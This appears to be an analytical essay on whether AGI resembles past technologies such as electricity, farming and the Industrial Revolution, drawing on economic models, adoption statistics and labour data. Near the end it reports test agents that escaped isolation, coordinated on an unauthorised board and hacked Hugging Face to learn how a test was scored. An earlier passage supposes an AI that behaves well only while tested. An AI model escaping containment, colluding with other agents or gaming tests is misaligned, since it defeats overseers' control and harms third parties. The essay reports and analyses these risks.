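Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quantifies one version of this trade-off by imagining a one-year pause in science. People would eventually be a little poorer and die a little younger, but the world would also enter what he calls the "time of perils", a period when small groups can engineer deadly viruses, a year later.

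A simplified version considers a child born as the time of perils begins, and that child's own future child. Each would have a lifetime's welfare of U. Without the pause, the first child spends one more year in danger, with an extra chance d of dying, and if that happens neither life is lived in full. The expected cost is 2dU. The benefits of science take so long to arrive that only the grandchild gets them. Higher income adds 0.125 per cent to the grandchild's lifetime welfare, and longer life adds 0.261 per cent. The costs and benefits are equal when

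2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d = 0.19%

Clancy's fuller models give a break-even risk of 0.13 to 0.15 per cent a year. He based his estimates of the actual risk on a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a risk of about 0.002 per cent a year and the experts' about 0.04 per cent, both well below break-even. If engineered pandemics killed many people but never ended civilisation, science would clearly be worth continuing.

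Extinction changes the result because it destroys the whole future. The superforecasters' answers imply a 0.00016 per cent chance each year that engineered viruses cause extinction, while the experts' imply 0.023 per cent, about 140 times as much. In the model with the more realistic treatment of health, the benefits of a year of science are worth roughly 8 days of the world's present welfare if the experts are right. A pause would then be better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 95 years of that welfare (8 days divided by 0.023 per cent). On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 years.

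Whether to speed up science therefore depends largely on whose estimate of a tiny probability we believe. Clancy prefers the superforecasters, partly because the people who best predicted other tournament participants' answers tended to give lower extinction risks. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. These are reasonable grounds, but superforecasters have since badly underestimated AI progress, while experts did better. The biosecurity experts' median is also shaky, because only 14 of them took part.

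Faster science could also shorten the dangerous period. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth raises the yearly risk but also makes societies rich enough to spend heavily on safety, so faster growth can reduce the total risk. Clancy finds some support for this in how quickly research has responded to new threats. American research funding shifted towards AIDS in the 1980s, and scientists around the world turned to Covid-19 in 2020. This is a good reason to fund defences but a weaker reason to speed up everything, because a new danger might arrive well before the defence against it.

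### How much extinction risk growth could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it much richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society chooses T to maximise

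e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u is the welfare a person gets from a given level of consumption. The best time to stop is when one more year's growth is worth exactly as much as the lives it puts at risk:

v(c) = g ÷ δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, because people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

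Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year. Society should continue until v reaches 10 ÷ 1 = 10. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must therefore grow to e^4, or 55, times its starting level, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so this society accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, society should stop once v reaches 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Since v starts at 6, it should never start using the AI.

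The result also changes sharply if extra consumption loses its value faster. Economists measure how fast this happens with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, but when γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling. If today's welfare is set at 6, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better. At a 1 per cent yearly risk, society should then stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

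Jones also considers a single gamble instead of a yearly risk. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for each reward.

| | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and half the usual death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does, because they directly offset the risk of death. Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result is hard to accept, and it partly reflects how the model counts lives. In the model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 per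 cent of people, although many would consider extinction much worse.

The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If a delay of a few years would greatly reduce the risk, waiting could be the better choice even when using the AI now is better than never using it.

Jones chose the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent as illustrations, and we can't get better estimates from the historical record. Even if AGI belonged in the same class as the 24 earlier technologies, their record would be compatible with any one-time risk from zero to about 12 per cent. For someone with γ = 2 who expects AI to bring only faster growth, that range includes both risks well worth taking and risks more than twice the acceptable limit.

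## Which past technologies AGI resembles

One way to estimate how AGI will turn out is to look at how similar technologies turned out. Forecasters call these past cases a reference class. The 24 general-purpose technologies are one candidate, but AGI may resemble only two of them closely, or none. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists still disagree widely about AI's economic impact because of their starting beliefs, rather than their beliefs about AI itself. The choice of reference class is largely a starting belief of this kind.

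### Electricity

The best-known case for comparing AI to electricity is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its main effects will take decades. They don't mean it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan places a stage called innovation, in which companies turn new methods into products, between invention and diffusion. In an example from a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, building a better language model is invention, using it in a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

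Progress at one stage of a technology's development doesn't guarantee progress at the next. Narayanan warns of a big gap between AI models and products, and notes that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful. This fits the history of electric motors, which first drove factory machinery in 1883 but raised productivity most in the 1920s. If AGI follows the same path, its benefits will come slowly, but governments will have years to deal with its harms.

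The comparison with electricity is a reason to expect gradual change, whether good or bad. Optimists tend to take more comfort from history than this comparison provides. Schlott (November 2026) accepts that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but considers history "a helpful guide". An earlier commentary in The Washington Times (2026) concedes that AI will create disparities in wealth and opportunity, but says progress has always done so. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, worry about job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality and mass surveillance.

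The comparison with electrification also fits today's AI better than AGI. Factory owners put off electrification partly because they had to replace their buildings, whereas AI runs on computers and phones that people already own. People also had to work out every new factory layout themselves, but a system that could do most intellectual work could write a legal research tool, test it and redesign a law firm's procedures around it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety rules and ordinary caution would still slow adoption in high-stakes work. Courts and hospitals probably would move slowly, but a software company might not.

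### Farming and the Industrial Revolution

A gloomier view is that the largest technological changes hurt most people who lived through them, though later generations gained. One critic of the optimists started with farming and industry, then asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. Excluding language and fire, the list was farming, writing, ironworking, fossil fuels, and the combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications.

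When the critic asked about near-term effects, the chatbot described mostly benefits. The critic then asked whether there was a plausible case that each transformation had been bad for most of the people it first affected, and the chatbot gave one for each of the five. The critic admits this was a leading question. A chatbot can make a plausible case for almost anything, so its answers add very little to the two examples that inspired the theory.

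The evidence for those two examples is mixed. Farming probably left early European farmers shorter than expected from their genes. In Britain, average real wages stagnated during Engels' pause but did not fall, and most people worked outside the new industries. Industrialisation was terrible for some groups, such as handloom weavers, but it is doubtful that most people ended up worse off than they would have been without it. Electricity fits the theory badly, because the first power plants in an area seem to have reduced infant deaths. Nobody has comparable evidence about the first people to use writing or iron.

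With so few cases, the result depends on how we judge the uncertain ones. If all five transformations hurt most people at first, Laplace's rule gives an 86 per cent chance that the next one will too. If only farming did, the chance is 29 per cent.

The critic also recognises exceptions such as vaccines, sanitation and infection control, which helped people almost immediately and continued to help them. The proposed explanation is that these technologies improve lives directly, while technologies that change production or give some groups more power tend to benefit the powerful first. The cotton gin supports this explanation. But the exceptions also include refrigerators and washing machines, which need electricity, and the critic lists electricity among the harmful transformations. Whether a technology counts as an exception can therefore depend on how narrowly it is defined.

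AGI could belong in both groups, since it might develop a cure for someone's illness and take over their job in the same year. The critic expects any harmful period to be much shorter than the thousands of years after farming began or the century or so after industrialisation. This prediction extrapolates from two cases, and the length of the harmful period is disputed in both. It is more convincing to argue only that large long-run gains are compatible with heavy losses for people alive during the change.

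### How fast an industrial revolution would be

People also use the Industrial Revolution to argue that AI could make economies grow far faster. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. A company could add AI workers much faster than a population can grow, and those workers could help produce more AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu find a speedup of this size plausible but don't think high confidence is justified.

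In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) considers the precedent misleading, even though growth in British income per person rose roughly 15-fold. Income per person grew by about 0.07 per cent a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02 per cent a year from 1850 to 1913. Clancy tests the comparison in two ways.

The first test is how unusual it is for a year's growth to reach ten times the average. Before industrialisation, ten times the average was only 0.7 per cent, and annual growth above that was relatively common. Growth at ten times the modern average is much rarer.

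The second test measures the acceleration against the ordinary ups and downs of the economy. Economists summarise these with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a year's growth from the average. As a formula:

new growth rate = today's average + (1.02 − 0.07) × (standard deviation today ÷ standard deviation before industrialisation)

Suppose, with invented figures, that annual growth averages 2 per cent today, and that its standard deviation was 5 percentage points before industrialisation and is 3 now. If growth follows a bell curve, it would have exceeded ten times its average in about 45 per cent of pre-industrial years, compared with about one year in a billion now. An acceleration as large as the earlier 0.95-point one, relative to the standard deviation, would raise today's growth by 0.95 × 3 ÷ 5, or 0.57 points, to about 2.6 per cent. With real data, Clancy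 gets about 2.8 per cent for the richest economies.

Clancy is right that the ratio of 15 means little. If medieval growth had averaged 0.14 per cent a year instead of 0.07, a difference too small to measure reliably, the ratio would be only 7. But the standard deviation is also a questionable measure. Pre-industrial income rose and fell mainly with the harvest, and it isn't clear why the size of those swings should bear on how much AGI could speed up growth. A good harvest was also soon followed by a bad one, whereas the growth from 1850 to 1913 was unprecedented because it continued. At 1.02 per cent a year, it raised income by about 90 per cent over the period, while growth of 0.07 per cent would have raised it by 4.5 per cent.

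The cause of the acceleration may be a better guide to AGI than its size. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that British growth took off because new technology let people produce more without more land, which had limited production. AI could do the same for labour, which limits production now. The essay concedes that it is hard to tell from current data how close this is.

Other methods give very different answers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through electrification and computers. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are very optimistic about AI's capabilities but think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. AI Impacts'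 *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's view of history as a sequence of growth modes. Hanson estimated in 2000 that world output doubled about every 900 years under farming and every 6 years or so under industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to a couple of weeks.

| Basis for the forecast | Growth a year | Time to double |
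|---|---|---|
| American trend since 1870 | 2% | 35 years |
| Clancy's second test | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Ten times today's growth | 20% | 4 years |
| Hanson's next growth mode | – | about 2 weeks |

Three of these five forecasts use the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, but their doubling times range from 25 years to two weeks. People can use the same precedent and still reach very different forecasts, because they can disagree about which of its features apply to AGI.

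### No close precedent

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, offers a way to reconcile the comparisons. AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and such technologies usually transform societies gradually and unevenly. But if AI eventually replaced human labour in most areas, Garfinkel would call it a revolutionary technology, most comparable to the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

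On this view, electricity could be a good guide to AI's early years but a poor guide to AGI. AGI would be revolutionary because it could make human labor unnecessary, which even the closest analogues did not do. After people gave up hunting for farming, they still did nearly all the work themselves, and factories needed millions of workers.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its risks, the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, and earlier computing in how it spreads. It lists seven past upheavals, including printing, the Black Death and the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed them all into new institutions.

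The list also includes the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. By 1600, that exchange and conquest together may have killed nine-tenths of the population of the Americas. European states absorbed the change, but many American societies did not survive it. An upheaval can look governable in hindsight mainly because the governments that survived it wrote the history.

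The historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks people choose historical parallels partly for comfort. In *Against historic normalization*, he describes how people facing uncertainty turn to history and find a story with a reassuring ending, which they rarely spell out. For example, people who fear a new fascism know that the old one lost, and people who compare AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, say less about Hiroshima. Tooze worries that such stories make people underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

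This accurately describes how many optimists use comparisons with steam and electricity. It fits the comparison with farming less well, because that comparison offers little comfort. A comforting analogy can also be correct, so we still need to check which features of past technologies AGI would share.

### The features that matter

The table shows how some past technologies compare with AGI on four features that the analogy depends on. The entries are simplifications.

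| | Left people with essential work | Pursued aims of its own | Invented things | Left time to correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and electricity | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Farming | Yes | Livestock, to a limited extent | No | Little, since the population came to depend on it |
| Vaccines and sanitation | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Printing and the microscope | Yes | No | Helped people to | Mostly |
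| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Not once a nuclear war starts |
| AGI | At first | Possibly | Yes | Uncertain |

### Whether people keep tasks that machines cannot do

Past machines took over some tasks and created others. Kishtainy attributes much of the rise in wages after the mid-nineteenth century to jobs that new technology created, such as engineer, telephone operator and software designer. Many recent innovations, including AI, have been aimed more at automating existing tasks than at creating new ones. The economist Charles Jones adds that earlier machines replaced physical work or narrow kinds of mental work, which made general human intelligence more valuable ("AI and Our Economic Future", Chinese translation, 2026).

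Jones argues that the tasks machines can't do will limit AI's effects, as a chain's weakest link limits its strength. Suppose making a product takes 100 equally long tasks, and none can replace another. If machines do 50 of them almost instantly and at almost no cost, workers can move to the other 50 and double output. With 90 tasks automated, output rises tenfold, and with 99 it rises a hundredfold. In each case, production still depends on people, so their wages can rise too.

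This changes once machines can do the hundredth task as cheaply as a person. Employers then have no reason to pay people more than the machines cost. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but expects this to take decades. AGI as usually defined covers only intellectual work, so physical jobs could remain until robots improve.

No past technology has eliminated the need for human labor in general, but motor vehicles largely eliminated the need for horses' labor. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. The comparison has limits, because people can own machines, vote for a share of the output, and prefer care from other people. But these protections depend on property and politics, and all the historical evidence of rising wages comes from economies that needed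 human workers.

### Whether it pursues aims of its own

A steam engine can explode, but it doesn't try to avoid being switched off. Of the 24 technologies, livestock come closest to being an exception, because they pursue food and mates whatever their owners want. Farmers spent thousands of years breeding them to be docile. Other useful animals have escaped control altogether. In 1935 Australians brought about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland, bred them, and released thousands of their offspring to eat beetles that damaged sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and their descendants now number perhaps 200 million.

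Unlike these animals, AGI might be able to outthink the people managing it. Companies also have strong reasons to build systems that pursue goals over long periods, because such systems can do more useful work. The danger is that a system ends up with aims its makers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to prevent this much as they control other automated systems, by monitoring them and limiting what they are allowed to do.

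Finding and fixing faults in AGI would be harder if the system resisted. The Comet's fuselage cracked in the water tank much as it had in the air, so engineers could trust the test. An AI with unintended aims might recognise a test and behave well until it was in use. Aviation became safer because investigators could find the causes of failures without having to overcome deliberate concealment by the aircraft. The aviation record is therefore weak evidence that people would make AGI safe in the same way.

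### Whether it invents

Earlier technologies changed how people invented things. Crafts sees the essence of the first Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than rapid productivity growth. Printing spread ideas and the microscope revealed bacteria, but a person still had to think of what to do next. Baily and colleagues call AI's effect on the innovation process a crucial open question, because a tool that improves research can raise growth for much longer than one like the light bulb.

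The clearest difference between AI and the technologies on the list of 24 is that AI now does some of the inventing. In an October 2026 lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a year in which AI had begun working at the frontier of science, sometimes without human direction (Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Clark has an obvious interest in presenting AI as important, but Moll and Imas, who doubt the boldest growth forecasts, also think an explosion in capabilities is already happening.

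Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest step in 200 years of automation, but also ask what would change if machines produced new ideas. How much that would matter depends on whether inventions get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose an AI takes 12 months to find an improvement that doubles its research speed, and each later improvement doubles it again. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 months and then just under 7, and progress keeps speeding up. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the next two take 18 months and then 27, and progress slows.

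In the faster case, the intervals add up to only 48 months, however many improvements there are. In practice, something would interrupt this, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that can't be rushed. But steam engines could not design better steam engines, so we can learn little from their slow improvement about where these limits are.

### Whether there is time to correct mistakes

Many of the historical successes involved decades of correction. Chemists warned about damage to the ozone layer in 1974, and governments agreed on a treaty 13 years later. Over 13 years, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year becomes 29 per cent larger. At 20 per cent a year it becomes nearly 11 times as large, so a government that took as long to respond would face a very different world.

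Slow diffusion would help, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but a technology can do enormous harm before it spreads. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, which has helped governments limit how many countries have them. But AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as Makrehchi points out, and nobody can reliably recall every copy.

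Money can also make people reluctant to stop. Tooze thinks this distinguishes AI from the Manhattan Project, since winding down the bomb programme would not have caused a stock market crash. But private investment on this scale has precedents. In 1847, at the height of Britain's Railway Mania, spending on new railways reached about 7 per cent of national income.

British railway companies resisted expensive safety rules for decades. In June 1889 part of an overcrowded excursion train rolled backwards down a hill near Armagh in Ireland and hit another train, killing about 80 people. Within three months Parliament passed a law that let the government require automatic brakes on passenger trains. Engineers already knew how to build the brakes, and the accident was small enough for the country to learn from it.

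## AI's first years measured against the historical pattern

Most people first tried generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years is a short record, but we can already compare it with the early years of electricity and computers. AI has spread quickly but changed national statistics very little, as computers and the internet did at first. Events inside AI companies are harder to match with anything in the history of electricity or aircraft.

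### How quickly people took it up

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use US figures to compare four technologies, counting years from each one's first usable product. They start with the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo for electricity, the first mass-market PCs for computers, the commercial opening of the internet, and GPT-2, an early language model, for AI.

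| | First usable product | Use at work | Years to reach roughly 40% of homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1896 | 10% of factory power after 8 years | 26 |
| Computers | 1977 | 25% of workers after 7 years | 22 |
| Internet | 1995 | 42% of workers after 6 years | 5 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 45% of workers after 7 years | 5–6 (share of adults) |

By this measure AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than computers or electricity. But the measure counts from GPT-2, which few people used for work. If we count from ChatGPT instead, AI reached 45 per cent of workers in about three and a half years. AI was also easier to adopt, because most workers already had a computer and an internet connection.

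These figures don't show how much each person uses AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to write one email counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day, much as a motor that turned a factory's old line shafts counted as electric power. Employers also report less use than workers do. The Census Bureau found that 24 per cent of American businesses with employees used AI for any purpose in October 2026, up from 17 per cent in November 2025.

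The fall in AI's cost has no close precedent. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI has been falling about 13-fold a year. The economist Diane Coyle cites Nordhaus's figures for light in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). People had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, but less than half a second by the late twentieth, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. At 13-fold a year, the cost of AI would fall that much in about four years. Users' bills fall much more slowly, though, because many people switch to newer, more capable models instead of paying less for the old ones.

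### Output per hour and labour's share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is about the average growth rate since the late 1940s, and below the roughly 3 per cent a year of the computer boom in the late 1990s and early 2000s. There is not yet a surge in productivity that could be attributed to AI.

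Even a surge would be hard to attribute to AI, because output per hour also rises when firms work their staff and machines harder. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) points out that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, but a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect rose by only 0.2 per cent over the year. Because the two figures cover different periods, the adjustment may not explain the whole gap. Productivity figures could also understate AI's benefits for now, if firms are reorganising in ways the national accounts don't count (the productivity J-curve).

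Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported that December. If the full-year figure is also below half, 2026 will be the first such year since records began in 1929. Labour's share had already fallen by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT, so what looks like the start of another Engels' pause may not be due to AI.

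The measure also leaves out people who work for themselves, so it can fall when people leave a payroll to go freelance. Esposito and Zhang note that the number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Nobody has worked out how much of the fall in labour's share comes from AI, self-employment or older causes. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls, if the economy grows fast enough.

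### Why payrolls could hide an effect on jobs

A new technology can cut jobs at existing businesses quickly, while the new businesses it makes possible may take years to hire many people. Esposito and Zhang looked for this pattern in the computer era. From 1982 to 1998, American firms in their first year as employers added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while older firms lost nearly a million. By 1998, firms that had started since 1978 employed 42 per cent of payroll workers.

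That doesn't show computers created those jobs, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, whatever the technology. So Esposito and Zhang also compared 84 industries by how closely automation patents matched their workers' occupations. In the more exposed industries, older firms had fallen behind by 1982. New firms seemed to make up part of the loss later, but that estimate is smaller than its statistical error.

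The AI analysis used records of job gains and losses at workplaces in 72 industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. Industries where language models could do more of the work did not detectably lose more jobs at existing workplaces or gain more at new ones. Existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6 per cent of 2019 employment on average, and 14.7 per cent in industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI. The margin of error on that 1.1-point difference is about 3.7 points either way, so a moderate loss or a small gain is still possible. In the average industry, new workplaces added more jobs than existing ones lost.

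Esposito and Zhang then built a model to estimate the effect they should have expected. In the model, AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient at using computing power, founders need less effort to start a project, and existing businesses take time to expand.

| | Largest fall in paid hours | Time until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| The gain arrives at once | 4.6% | 3 years |
| The gain spreads over seven years | 0.23% | nearly 7 years |
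| AI has no effect on hours | 0% | – |

Payroll records rule out the first case, since a 4.6 per cent fall would have been obvious. They can't distinguish the second from the third, because a 0.23 per cent fall is too small to separate from everything else that affects employment. The lack of a visible effect by early 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none is coming.

The model's recovery is also weak evidence about AGI, because the model assumes a single 50 per cent gain in efficiency and some human review of every task AI does, so employers always need people. If people in the model respond to higher incomes by choosing considerably more leisure, paid hours are still about 0.5 per cent lower after 15 years, although consumption is higher. Both researchers work at micro1, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, so they have an interest in the view that AI creates new work.

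### Young workers in exposed jobs

Records of individual workers are more worrying. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI does the work rather than helping someone do it. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks online work profiles, used a similar method and found a gap of 20 per cent by August 2026.

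These results are compatible with finding no effect across industries. If young people in exposed jobs make up 2 per cent of an industry's workers and their number falls by 16 per cent, the industry loses only 0.32 per cent of its jobs, far less than Esposito and Zhang's margin of error. The handloom weavers' losses were similarly hard to see in the national average wage.

AI may not have caused the whole decline among young workers. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked AI use to administrative records and ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent two years after adoption. That is good evidence about early chatbots, but AI agents can now do much longer tasks.

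Two studies cited by Esposito and Zhang found that AI raised the number of new firms by roughly 10 to 20 per cent in the industries where it is most useful to founders. But the studies mostly count applications and registrations, and many of the new firms are small. If AI lets one founder do the work of five employees, the increase in firms may not create many jobs.

### Two reasons to doubt a quick boom

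Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues that people have to check AI's output in a way they mostly didn't with earlier computers, a burden he calls the "verification tax". Unlike a spreadsheet, which calculates reliably, AI can produce a convincing legal brief that cites nonexistent cases. In April 2026, opposing lawyers found such errors in a court filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms.

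Suppose a lawyer takes six hours to write a brief. If AI drafts it in a few minutes, the lawyer saves almost two hours when checking takes four hours, but loses just over an hour when checking takes seven. Frey expects large gains only where errors do little harm and are easy to find. In one large study of customer support, for example, AI raised productivity by about 14 per cent, with most of the benefit going to beginners.

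His strongest evidence on the other side is out of date. In a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took about 19 per cent longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A year later, METR (2026) reported that its follow-up was unreliable because more programmers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI, but it thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more by then. In METR's survey of technical workers (2026), the typical respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had reasons to doubt the size of these reported gains, and programmers in the earlier trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

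Frey still held his view in November, when he was interviewed for Partridge (2026), *Carl Benedikt Frey*. His view is convincing for law and medicine, where someone has to answer for mistakes. But the verification tax should shrink as AI makes fewer errors, and it is already small where a computer can check the result, as with many programs and mathematical proofs. AGI could presumably do much of the remaining checking itself.

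Coyle argues that growth comes from problems people still want solved, so a technology stops driving growth once it has made something cheap and plentiful. Electricity generation is now about 2 per cent of Britain's GDP, and printing 0.5 per cent, although the economy could not function as it does without them. She expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while people spend more on things like trust, relationships and handmade goods.

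This is a good reason not to judge AI's long-run importance by the size of the AI industry, but a weaker reason to doubt a boom in the meantime, since electricity added almost a percentage point a year to American growth in the 1920s. The argument also depends on people still wanting enough things from each other that machines can't supply. Moll and Imas note that even Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. That scenario also has 12 per cent unemployment.

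### AI that speeds up AI research

AI is having a much clearer effect on AI research than on the wider economy. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). It had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

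METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If so, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that its estimate was 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The evidence mostly covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the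 central estimate.

For decades, engineers have used computers to design better chips, but AI is starting to do some of the research itself. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon do so.

A doubling at one company shows that a technology can greatly speed up its own development while having little visible effect on national productivity, so slow economic growth doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving slowly. Progress may not keep speeding up, though, if new improvements get harder to find.

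### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its most advanced models, which were supposed to be cut off from the internet. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes how an AI agent escaped from the test environment, got online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

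AI systems have broken out of a safety test to find out how it would be graded, and have coordinated an attack on another company's computers. Electricity and aircraft have killed many people, but generators and airliners don't act on their own. Escaped animals are a closer precedent, though they don't coordinate attacks of this kind.

This break-in is good evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their makers did not intend, and that isolating them can fail. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use, because these agents were taking a hacking test, and METR found no sign that they were trying to hurt anyone. People discovered the break-in and investigated it, as they would an aviation near miss.

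### What would favour each comparison

Outside the AI companies, AI's record so far fits the comparison with electricity fairly well. The comparison would look stronger if productivity rose gradually over the next decade, first in firms that had reorganised around AI, and if the speed-up in AI research levelled off. Growth of 4 or 5 per cent for a few years would still fit, since AI is spreading faster than electricity did.

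Sustained growth far above any past rate would support the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, especially if average pay stagnated for years before rising. A short boom in data-centre construction would not be enough, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive.

The strongest evidence that AGI has no close precedent would be new kinds of work that need hardly any people. Esposito and Zhang propose measuring this by dividing the paid hours in new activities by the paid hours that automation removes. If automation removes 100 hours and new activities need 109, the ratio is 1.09, which is also their rough figure for American job titles between 1990 and 2018. A ratio that stayed far below 1, even after counting freelancers and founders, would suggest that machines were doing the new work as well as the old. AI research that kept accelerating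 with fewer and fewer people, or more systems that evaded their tests, would also be evidence that AGI has no close precedent.

In the model where AI's gains spread over seven years, paid hours take nearly that long to recover, so a ratio below 1 in the next few years would be compatible with all three comparisons.
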